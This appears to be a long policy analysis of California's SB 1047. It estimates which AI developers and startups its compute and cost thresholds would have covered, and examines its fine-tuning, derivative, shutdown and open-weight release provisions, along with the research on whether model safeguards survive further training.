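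For smaller companies, one can estimate the computing used in training from figures they publish. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on any token, which reduces the total. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a startup's flagship model with 13 billion active weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

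Reflection, a startup that builds open-weight models, released Beam 1.0 in October 2026. The model uses 23.4 billion weights per token, according to the newsletter Turing Post. The open-weight models that Magic lists for comparison were trained on 15.5 trillion to 33 trillion tokens. Training Beam on that many tokens would have taken about 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Reflection would have needed more than 700 trillion tokens.

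| Developer and model | Year | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| xAI, Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500% |
| Arcee, Trinity Large | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3% |
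| Magic, largest current run | 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6% |
| Reflection, Beam 1.0 | 2026 | 2 to 5 × 10^24 | 2–5% |

The 2026 figures leave out any training after the main run, but that training would have to be enormous to change the result. Some large companies also train models far below the threshold. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model with 35 billion active weights, which would have needed nearly 480 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

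Two years after the letters, ordinary startups that train their own models are still about 20 to 80 times below the threshold. At the 2024 price of $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP, Inflection-2 would have cost about $14 million and Mistral Large 2 about $29 million. Startups have also become better at building models without large training runs. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The deleted performance clause might have covered the developer of a cheap but capable model like Magic's, but the text that passed would have exempted it.

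### The young laboratories that could reach it

A few new companies have raised enough money to pass both of SB 1047's tests soon, and Reflection is the clearest case. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month for chips from July 2026 through 2029. At Magic's price, Reflection could buy 10^26 FLOP with less than two months of those payments. It would have to spend nearly all of that computing on one model, and companies usually divide their computing among many projects. But the contract runs for three and a half years, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch cites a report that Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027. That model could well be the first from a company of this kind to meet both tests.

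Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a deal with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of chips, starting in early 2027, according to FutureSearch. OpenAI's fleet used about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, a gigawatt of chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days. FutureSearch's median estimate for Discovery Loop, which the former Google scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues launched in August 2026, is 0.21 gigawatts, which would be enough for 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

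All three are startups by any normal definition, and Wiener's statement that the bill did not apply to startups would have misled their founders. But they are very unusual startups. Reflection's investors valued it at $25 billion before their latest investment, according to Turing Post, and a company that can pay $150 million a month for chips can also pay for legal advice.

Forecasts suggest many more models will follow. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a range of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts count models, and a few companies may release most of them. Neither applies a dollar floor, so both would overstate coverage if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than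 $100 million. They still undermine the idea that SB 1047 would only ever have covered a handful of models.

### What counted as training?

The enrolled text did not define training, and that omission mattered more as training methods changed. Companies now usually train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers to problems. Reinforcement learning can use very little computing or a lot. Magic's model scored above 90% on a well-known mathematics contest after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much computing as its pretraining, but the company presumes that leading models use orders of magnitude more computing for this stage.

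Suppose a startup spent 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and the same amount on reinforcement learning. If both stages counted, the total was 1.2 × 10^26, and the model was covered as long as the computing cost more than $100 million. If only pretraining counted, the startup was below the threshold. The reinforcement learning could not have counted as fine-tuning, because the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a model that was already covered. Counting both stages seems the more natural reading, since the bill referred to the computing used to train the model without limiting it to one stage, but a company with a lot of money at stake would have had some reason to argue that only pretraining counted.

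The bill did not explain whether the computing a developer "used" to train a model included the computing used to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Producing that data does not change the new model's weights. Experiments and abandoned runs look easier to exclude, since they trained other models. California's later law, SB 53, settled part of this by counting computing used to train, modify or fine-tune a model, according to JD Supra.

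### Could a regulator have lowered the threshold?

The startup policy group Engine (2024) acknowledged on 6 August that the new thresholds were an improvement but thought they would not protect startups for long. It argued that computing would get cheaper and that a regulator would have the power to change the threshold. The regulator might raise it to keep up with the most advanced models, or lower it because developers could do more with less, much as the federal income tax came to reach more people over time.

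Raising the computing threshold would have exempted models, so it posed no threat to startups. Lowering it could have brought in more companies, but only those whose training runs met the $100 million cost floor, which the regulator could not change. At Magic's 2026 price, $100 million buys about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have added only runs costing between $100 million and $245 million. If computing cost less than $1 per 10^18 FLOP, lowering the threshold would have changed nothing, because any run costing $100 million would already have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

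Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to complain that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the regulator. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in June that any new threshold had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. But these requirements were loose enough to leave the regulator plenty of discretion.

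The legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, but only by passing another bill. The committee itself wrote that the threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action" if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harm. Opponents could reasonably cite this as a sign of where the law might go.

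## Would fine-tuning or building on another company's model have brought duties?

Far more startups build on other companies' models than train large models of their own. Some fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data, and others write software around a model without changing its weights. If SB 1047 had put duties on either group, its $100 million training-cost threshold would have protected very few small companies.

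Andreessen Horowitz argued in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law", and that this "sweeps in startups". The claim was wrong under every version of the bill, including the one in print at the time.

### Derivatives and developers

The firm relied on the definition of a "covered model derivative". It correctly pointed out that the definition included copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" and set no minimum amount of computing or money for them. Connecting a covered model to a search tool, or copying it unchanged, was enough to create a derivative.

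But the bill put its duties on a "developer", and owning a derivative did not make a company a developer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had rewritten the definition to mean a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough computing. Until 2027, the fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup that modified a covered model with less than that had a derivative but did not take on these duties. The derivative category mainly determined how far the original developer was responsible for other people's copies.

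Law firms described the July text differently. Orrick (2024) wrote on 19 July that the bill would regulate only those who train or fine-tune "the most powerful and well-funded AI models". Foley & Lardner (2024) said more loosely that it focused on companies "training or providing" covered models or their derivatives, which would include a startup selling a modified model. A founder who read only Foley's summary could have reached the same conclusion as Andreessen Horowitz, which had less excuse because it cited the bill clause by clause.

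In the summer of 2024 there was also no covered model to modify. Orrick noted that no publicly disclosed model had passed the computing threshold, and the three that Andreessen Horowitz counted had passed only the lower fine-tuning threshold. A startup could have spent $10 million fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that August without taking on duties under the bill. The same would have been true of Reflection's Beam 1.0 in October 2026.

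The firm correctly identified one mistake by its opponents. Wiener and the committee's staff both wrote that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. Under the June and July texts, a company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a model that had cost more than $100 million. The fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure, so the company could have spent far less on fine-tuning.

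### How the rule changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August, over which the fine-tuning rule changed in three steps. The last column below shows roughly what a company starting from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have spent to reach the threshold, at the 2024 price of $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP.

| Text (2024) | Fine-tuning that could bring duties | Approximate cost |
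|---|---|---|
| 16 April | None | – |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original model's FLOP | $35 million |
| 20 June to 3 July | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $42 million |
| Late August and enrolled | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | $42 million |

The spring versions of the bill were the most lenient toward people who modified models. The California Legislature's April text counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much work went into the changes, and applied the main duties only to covered models that were not derivatives. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the bill at that stage, a company with a derivative had no duties because every requirement fell on the original developer.

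The original developers were therefore the ones with reason to worry in April. Someone else could train a published model with more computing power than its creator had used, and the result would still be a derivative of the creator's model. Another commentary, *Thoughts on SB 1047*, complained that the bill had no reasonable way to tell a modified model from a new one. Read literally, the text also let a large company avoid the main duties by training a small open model for another 10^26 FLOP, because the result was a derivative.

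The California Legislature's text of 5 June closed that gap. A model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. Past this point, Mowshowitz explained in a passage quoted by MultiState, the model "becomes their responsibility, not yours". For the first time, a company could take on duties by fine-tuning a model, though only if it spent tens of millions of dollars.

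The percentage was awkward to apply because a company had to know how much computing the original developer had used, and most leading developers do not publish that. The text also did not specify whether the original training counted towards the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million thresholds for covering the new model. If it did not, the new model would have been covered only if the company had reached both thresholds itself.

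The committee's fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP removed both problems, but its staff thought the number might be much too high, because the original developer stayed responsible for any modification that used less than nearly a third of the original computing. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the reported training data. Their answer was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the figure from 2027.

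This gave startups a real reason for concern, because the July text had no dollar floor to limit a cut. Every cut would have moved some responsibility from the original developer to the companies fine-tuning its model. The Division would have had little use for safety protocols from thousands of tiny firms, but the bill did not rule out requiring them. Andreessen Horowitz came close to this argument when it complained about the regulator's discretion, but it claimed the bill already imposed duties on anyone who modified a model.

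The August amendments largely removed the danger by adding the $10 million floor, which Calvin stressed no government agency could change. He also described a second fix for open models, which many others may have fine-tuned before a startup downloads them. If earlier users had already put 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP into fine-tuning a model, a startup adding a little more might have feared that the combined total would bring it duties. The amendments made clear that a company had duties only if its own fine-tuning reached the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up a large job to stay under the threshold.

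### What the threshold meant in practice

Suppose Meta had published a model large enough for the bill to cover, and the ten-person X-ray software company fine-tuned it on eight rented H100 chips for a week. At $2 per chip-hour, the 1,344 chip-hours would have cost about $2,700. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, the job would have used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about one fifteen-thousandth of the threshold, which the eight chips would have taken almost 300 years to reach.

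A company would have needed about 21 million chip-hours, costing around $42 million, to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would then have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties as a company that had trained one from scratch.

The $10 million floor would have made no difference to either company at first. At 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the computing threshold, so any company that reached the threshold would already have spent far more. The floor would have exempted a company only if the price had fallen below 33 cents per 10^18 FLOP, equivalent to renting an H100 for less than 48 cents an hour. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. The state agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue new computing thresholds, so the FLOP figure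 would have decided most cases for at least the first year.

After that, the $10 million floor would have been the small company's main protection. Even if the agency had cut the computing threshold to almost nothing, the X-ray company could have spent 3,700 times as much on its fine-tuning without becoming a developer. The startups most likely to reach the floor would have been those that did a great deal of reinforcement learning on a published model, which seems to count as fine-tuning under the bill when the original model is already covered. Few small companies spend that much on one job. At Magic's 2026 price, $10 million buys more than twice the computing used in Magic's largest run.

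### An oddity in the final text

The August amendments also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake. The enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. This wording was in the 22 August text but not the June text. At 2024 prices, only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and about $42 million would have produced a derivative. The X-ray company's $2,700 job would not have produced one, but attaching the same model to a search tool would have.

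The drafters probably copied the $10 million condition from the definition of a covered model, where it kept small companies out, without noticing that it had the opposite effect in the definition of a derivative. The lawyers who summarised the bill don't seem to have noticed either:

- Gibson Dunn wrote that derivatives included copies of covered models, modified or not.
- Pillsbury, another law firm, listed fine-tuned covered models as derivatives without mentioning any cost.
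- Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, included the $10 million condition but reversed the computing test, stating that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The bill's supporters presumably meant a derivative to be a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is how the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines it in explaining the bill from the sponsors' side. Mowshowitz, also a supporter, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine-tuned model remained a derivative unless it passed the computing threshold.

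The mistake would not have put duties on any startup, because a company that spent so little on fine-tuning was not a developer, whether or not its copy counted as a derivative. The mistake could have helped the original developer, which had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks. That developer might have argued that this duty did not cover cheaply fine-tuned copies, the kind that worried the Assembly committee's staff. The argument would probably have failed, because the developer still had to test how other people might modify its model and was still responsible for harm that the covered model itself materially enabled. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

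### Application builders

A company that built a product on a covered model without changing the weights had no duties under any version. The April text excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from the definition of a developer, along with end users and several kinds of computing platform. The Assembly committee deleted that list in June because it created loopholes. Its staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a computing cluster and claiming to be an excluded platform. The new definition still did not cover application builders, since they did not train anything, but it no longer mentioned them. The new definition of a derivative also still included any copy of a covered model "combined with other software", which describes most AI products. A founder comparing the two texts could easily have thought the bill had withdrawn a protection.

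Gibson Dunn read the final bill as applying to companies that develop covered models or supply the computing, and "not to companies that merely use covered models". The sponsors' summary gives the same scope, except that the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers also covered a developer's contractors. The enrolled text would have voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill onto a customer in exchange for access to a model, so OpenAI could not have made startups pay for its own violations as a condition of using its models.

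Application builders could still have suffered indirect harm. Andreessen Horowitz warned that builders might suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if the Attorney General obtained an order shutting it down. A startup that used the model through its developer's servers could have lost access this way. The August amendments made such an order less likely but did not rule it out.

### Cloud operators

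The bill would have put duties on companies that rent out computing, but only if they had a cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A young cloud company with a cluster that large would have had the same duties as Microsoft.

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, these operators had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. They also had to be able to shut down the computing the customer was using. A first violation could cost up to $50,000 and later ones up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

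The trigger for the operator's checks was loosely worded. Because fine-tuning could also produce a covered model, an operator might have applied the checks at 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. A customer running a popular product could use that much computing in a year without training anything, and the operator would then have had to ask what the computing was for. Such a customer would have been spending at least $42 million at 2024 prices.

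## Would the bill have stopped developers releasing open-weight models?

Opponents gave two reasons for their claim that SB 1047 would end open-weight release. Some said developers could not meet the shutdown duty, because they cannot switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. Others objected that developers would be responsible for versions of their models that other people made. The shutdown objection was to the bill's wording, and the August amendments resolved it, but no amendment removed the responsibility for other people's versions.

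| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | The developer's duty about other people's versions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | The model and all copies, on machines controlled by "a person" | Reasonable safeguards against their use for critical harm |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under open licences | Same |
| 20 June to 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Reasonable assurance that they posed no unreasonable risk |
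| Enrolled text | Training, plus models and derivatives the developer controlled | Reasonable care to keep them from posing unreasonable risks |

### The shutdown duty before July

The bill's 16 April text required a developer to be able to stop a covered model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". If "a person" meant the developer, an open release made little difference, because the developer only had to stop the model on its own computers. If it meant anybody, Meta would have needed a way to stop a model on a stranger's laptop, and so could not have published the weights. The first reading makes more sense, since nobody could have complied under the second, but a careful lawyer would still have worried about the second. Models with a limited duty exemption were not subject to the requirement, so a developer that could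 vouch that its model qualified could have published it under either reading.

The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. The definition of a full shutdown still included the X-ray company's copy of an open model if the company ran it on Microsoft's cloud, because that copy was on a cluster operator's machines. The same amendments excluded any model that someone had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. MultiState explained this exception as an answer to people who feared that only closed models could comply.

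In practice, the exception covered standard licences that anyone could accept. Meta's Llama licence fitted that description for almost everyone, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". This was fair, since the exception never mentioned open source or published weights.

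The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the next change. Its staff wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the committee wanted developers to be able to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than the model itself. The committee's amendments deleted the June exception and defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model", or stopping all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the bill required shutdown capabilities only for models that developers themselves controlled.

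### Andreessen Horowitz's textual point

The committee's wording did not quite match its staff's description. The duty applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but there was no such limit for covered models. Wiener had written in July that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that this was "not accurate". The firm was right if the words "a covered model" are read by themselves.

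The bill's definition of a derivative weakened the point considerably, because it included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded copy of published weights is an unmodified copy, so the shutdown duty applied to it only if the original developer controlled it. "A covered model" therefore most naturally meant the original model on the developer's own machines. Andreessen Horowitz's reading would also have made the control requirement pointless for unmodified copies, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

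Still, a downloaded copy of a covered model is, in ordinary language, a covered model. A company about to publish a model that had cost $200 million would not have wanted to risk a lawsuit over which definition took priority.

The California Legislature settled the question in the enrolled bill by limiting the shutdown requirement to "a covered model controlled by a developer". Under this late-August wording, a developer that published its weights would have needed only to be able to shut down its own training runs and the copies it ran itself.

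Andreessen Horowitz made two further complaints about the duty, and both were weak even in July. It argued that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether its model will be covered. But coverage depended on the amount of computing and its price, and a developer would know in advance that it was planning to spend $100 million on a training run. The firm also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors that hackers could exploit. The bill did not require a hidden mechanism in the weights, and a developer that served a model from its own data centres could comply by being able to stop the servers.

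### Li's article and the replies

Fei-Fei Li made the kill switch central to the most widely noticed criticism of the bill, an article in the business magazine Fortune. Li (2024) argued that developers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared someone might delete the programs they had downloaded. The article appeared on 6 August, when the July version of the bill was still current.

The fear of deletion had little basis. The July text let a court order a developer to delete a covered model, but the order would have bound the developer, who could not delete files from other people's computers. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected in his reply *Dear Fei-Fei* that the deletion requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original developer's control. That was the better interpretation of the July text, though it was less settled than Marcus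 suggested.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended the bill against many of its critics, was fairer to Li on this point. It called the question of whether she misrepresented the bill "more ambiguous" and acknowledged the unqualified phrase. However, it wrongly described the versions before 20 June as unambiguously requiring developer control. The April text referred to "a person", and the early June text included cluster operators.

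Some people still cited the shutdown duty after the legislature had narrowed it. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview published while the bill was on Newsom's desk, law professor Mark Lemley listed technology companies' objections. One was that open-source developers cannot track changes to their code or ensure that an "off switch" works. The enrolled text no longer required an off switch for copies outside the developer's control. The difficulty of tracking changes remained, but it concerned a different duty.

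Li also predicted that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. She conceded that academic models were below the threshold but argued that universities would reach it if governments funded them properly. To reach it, a university would have needed to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model. Even then, the bill would have applied to Stanford, which is private, but apparently not to a state university such as Berkeley, because the bill's definition of a person ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The bill was more likely to affect most academics as users of other people's models, if it led companies to stop publishing weights.

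### Responsibility for other people's versions

The enrolled text used the phrase "controlled by the developer" to limit several duties besides shutdown, including supervising staff and reporting safety incidents. It omitted the phrase from the duties that mattered most to anyone publishing weights. The safety protocol's tests, the safeguards required before release and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk all covered derivatives too, whoever made them.

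Developers' responsibility for derivatives was deliberate. The bill's 8 April text already required them to have reasonable safeguards to stop people from making a derivative and using it to cause a critical harm. Later versions changed the standard developers had to meet but kept that responsibility. The drafting error over cheaply fine-tuned copies might have given a developer's lawyers an argument, but it was a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

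The case that these duties would have blocked open release goes as follows:

- A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version someone else made from it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.
- Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards by training it further.
- A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, watch how people use them or cut off a dangerous user.
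- Therefore, if a model without its safeguards could seriously help someone to make a biological weapon, for example, its developer could not lawfully have published the weights.

A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter requests and ban customers, so it might have been allowed to sell access to the same model. In that sense Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. Brookings also accepted that the bill would make open release harder to the extent that a jury found it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities.

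The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model even after others had fine-tuned it extensively, and that it was "not clear that this is possible". This overstated the duty, since the bill asked for reasonable assurance, but the staff were right that developers did not know how to make safeguards last through fine-tuning.

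Some other requirements also suited closed models better. A developer had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's harmful actions back to that model, which is harder when anyone can alter it, although the bill required this only "to the extent reasonably possible". The bill also did not make clear when a developer's yearly obligations, including an audit with no end date, would stop. A company can retire a closed model by switching it off, but people may go on using published weights for years.

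### What open-source organisations asked for

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three of the best-known open-source organisations, wrote to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes language models. The three groups were more measured than most opponents. They supported the aim of responsible development, praised CalCompute and asked for changes to the bill.

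Their main objection concerned derivatives. Developers would have to identify tests that gave reasonable assurance about versions they had not made, and the organisations thought a developer acting in good faith might be unable to do this. They compared it to asking the maker of a word processor to give assurance that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works against a law covering every misuse, but SB 1047 covered only critical harms that the model caused or materially enabled. A word processor contributes almost nothing to a kidnapping, and a kidnapping does far less harm than a mass-casualty event. A closer comparison would be a program that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and its publisher would find it much harder to disclaim responsibility.

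The organisations also complained that the bill's definition of an open-source model was too narrow because it excluded models released with restrictions on their use. They were right about the definition, but it did not determine who had to comply with the bill. In the July text, the definition mattered mainly for an advisory committee on open-source AI, and the enrolled text dropped it.

The August amendments addressed several of the letter's points. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care and abolished the Frontier Model Division, whose broad latitude the organisations had criticised, but they kept the responsibility for derivatives. Mozilla still warned Newsom of "the serious harm this bill may do to the open source ecosystem" in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published after the bill had passed.

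According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. He pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which protected people who modified models, and to the amendments about models "controlled by the developer", which removed an impossible shutdown duty. Neither change helped a company decide whether it could publish a very capable model when someone might remove its safeguards the next day.

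Other critics rejected the bill's whole approach. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was not one of them. He argued elsewhere that legislators should regulate harmful applications and leave the general-purpose technology alone. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, urged Newsom to "regulate use cases" in a comment on the *Open Letter*. Regulating applications works well for fraud or biased hiring, where the state can find and punish the company responsible. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because a rule about applications is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

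### How far the duty reached

The bill contained several limits that narrow the argument against it, and opponents rarely mentioned them.

One exclusion covered harms from information that people could already find in sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Those sources could include an open-weight model too small for the bill to cover. If people could already get the same dangerous explanation from such a model, harm from a larger model repeating it would not have counted as a critical harm. The exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have protected the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack itself.

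The model also had to cause the harm or "materially" enable it. A model that only corrected the spelling in an attacker's plans would not have met that test. A court would probably have considered how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it.

Most importantly, the ban applied only if an unreasonable risk remained. A developer could test the model, including versions with the safeguards removed, and publish the weights if even those versions gave no serious help in causing a critical harm. The argument against open release does not apply to such a model, because removing its safeguards exposes nothing dangerous. In 2024 every open-weight model probably met this standard. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that people planning mock chemical and biological attacks did not do significantly better with Llama 3 and the internet than with the internet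 alone. The bill would not have covered Llama 3 anyway.

The duty would therefore have blocked the release of weights only for a model that met all of these conditions:

- its training had passed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold;
- without its safeguards, it could materially help someone cause mass casualties or damage on the scale the bill described;
- that help went beyond what people could already get elsewhere;
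- the developer had no other way to bring the risk down to a reasonable level.

The bill was meant to stop the release of such a model. Opponents could still object that the benefits of publishing it outweighed the danger, or that a foreign company would soon publish something similar. But they could not fairly call the bill's effect a drafting mistake, and few argued openly that companies should be free to publish a model that met these conditions.

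The more plausible harm concerns models just short of that point. There was no agreed test for how much help was too much, and a jury might have judged the developer's decision years later, after a disaster. One of the bill's factors for judging reasonable care could also have counted against open developers, because a court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, most of which kept their weights private and could monitor their customers. A cautious legal department might therefore have advised against publishing models that were in fact safe enough. This fear was reasonable, though the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

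### Engine's supply argument

A company that publishes a model for free earns little directly from it, so even a modest legal risk might outweigh the benefit. The same risk would hardly deter a company that sells access for billions of dollars a year. This difference is the best support for many startups' prediction that the bill would harm them indirectly.

Engine gave the clearest explanation of the consequences for startups. It argued in its letter that open models save a startup from the expensive parts of model development, so the company can spend its money on fine-tuning and its own product. Competition among developers also lowers prices and raises quality for startups that buy access to closed models. If legal risk led large companies to release fewer open models, startups would lose a free resource and some bargaining power, even though the bill did not regulate them.

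Commenters on the *Open Letter* made the same argument more bluntly. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote that the open community was "reliant on pre trained LLMs put out by big orgs" and that the bill would make it far too risky for those companies to publish weights. Cole Roberts, who ran a company building AI for healthcare, wrote that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. That dependence was real, and the X-ray company is in exactly the same position. But Roberts also wrote that the bill "kills that opportunity", which would have been true only if companies had stopped publishing models below the threshold as well.

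Engine objected in its 6 August letter that the bill required a safety determination before training, but this seems to describe the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly committee had abolished in June. Developers still had to write a safety protocol before training, but they did not have to certify at that stage that the model was safe.

Engine's argument holds only if large companies would have published less, startups need models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and nobody else would have filled the gap. The bill gave companies a reason to hold back only covered models. A startup whose software reads X-rays can usually do well with a smaller model fine-tuned on medical images. A six-month delay in the best free models would have hurt it somewhat, but it could still have offered its product. Startups whose products need the strongest available model, such as coding agents, would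 have been hurt more.

### Can safeguards survive release?

If developers could build safeguards that survive training meant to remove them, they could satisfy the bill's duty about derivatives and still publish their weights. Researchers were working on such safeguards while the legislature debated the bill. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a training method that made safeguards much harder to remove. One coauthor, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit whose political arm sponsored SB 1047. The result would have helped the bill's supporters, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the tests could make such safeguards look far weaker.

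In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed text about biological threats from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Their models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with earlier protections, and removing the text did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. Several of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, which had told Wiener a year earlier that it might be impossible to give assurances about derivatives.

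The method was tested on small models, with 6.9 billion weights, which could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. It also seems less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it. By 2025, then, a developer could have pointed to a real precaution against biological misuse of published weights, but not to a comparable one against hacking.

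### Open releases without the law

Developers have since made release decisions much like the ones SB 1047 would have required. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, after delaying the release for further safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

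Developers covered by SB 1047 would have had to answer essentially the same questions: what could someone turn the model into, and how much would that add to what people already had? OpenAI's answers would have supported publication, but the bill would not have covered gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported that training the model used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

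Meta, one of the bill's leading opponents, adopted a similar rule four months after the veto. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) committed the company not to release any model it judged high-risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons until it had reduced the risk. An important difference from a law is that Meta could set and change this policy itself. But the policy makes it hard to argue that banning the release of dangerous models was incompatible with an open-weight strategy.

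Meta then became less committed to that strategy. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without publishing the weights. Safety was one stated reason, but commercial competition probably mattered at least as much. Startups that had built on Llama thus faced the loss that Engine had predicted, even though SB 1047 had not become law.

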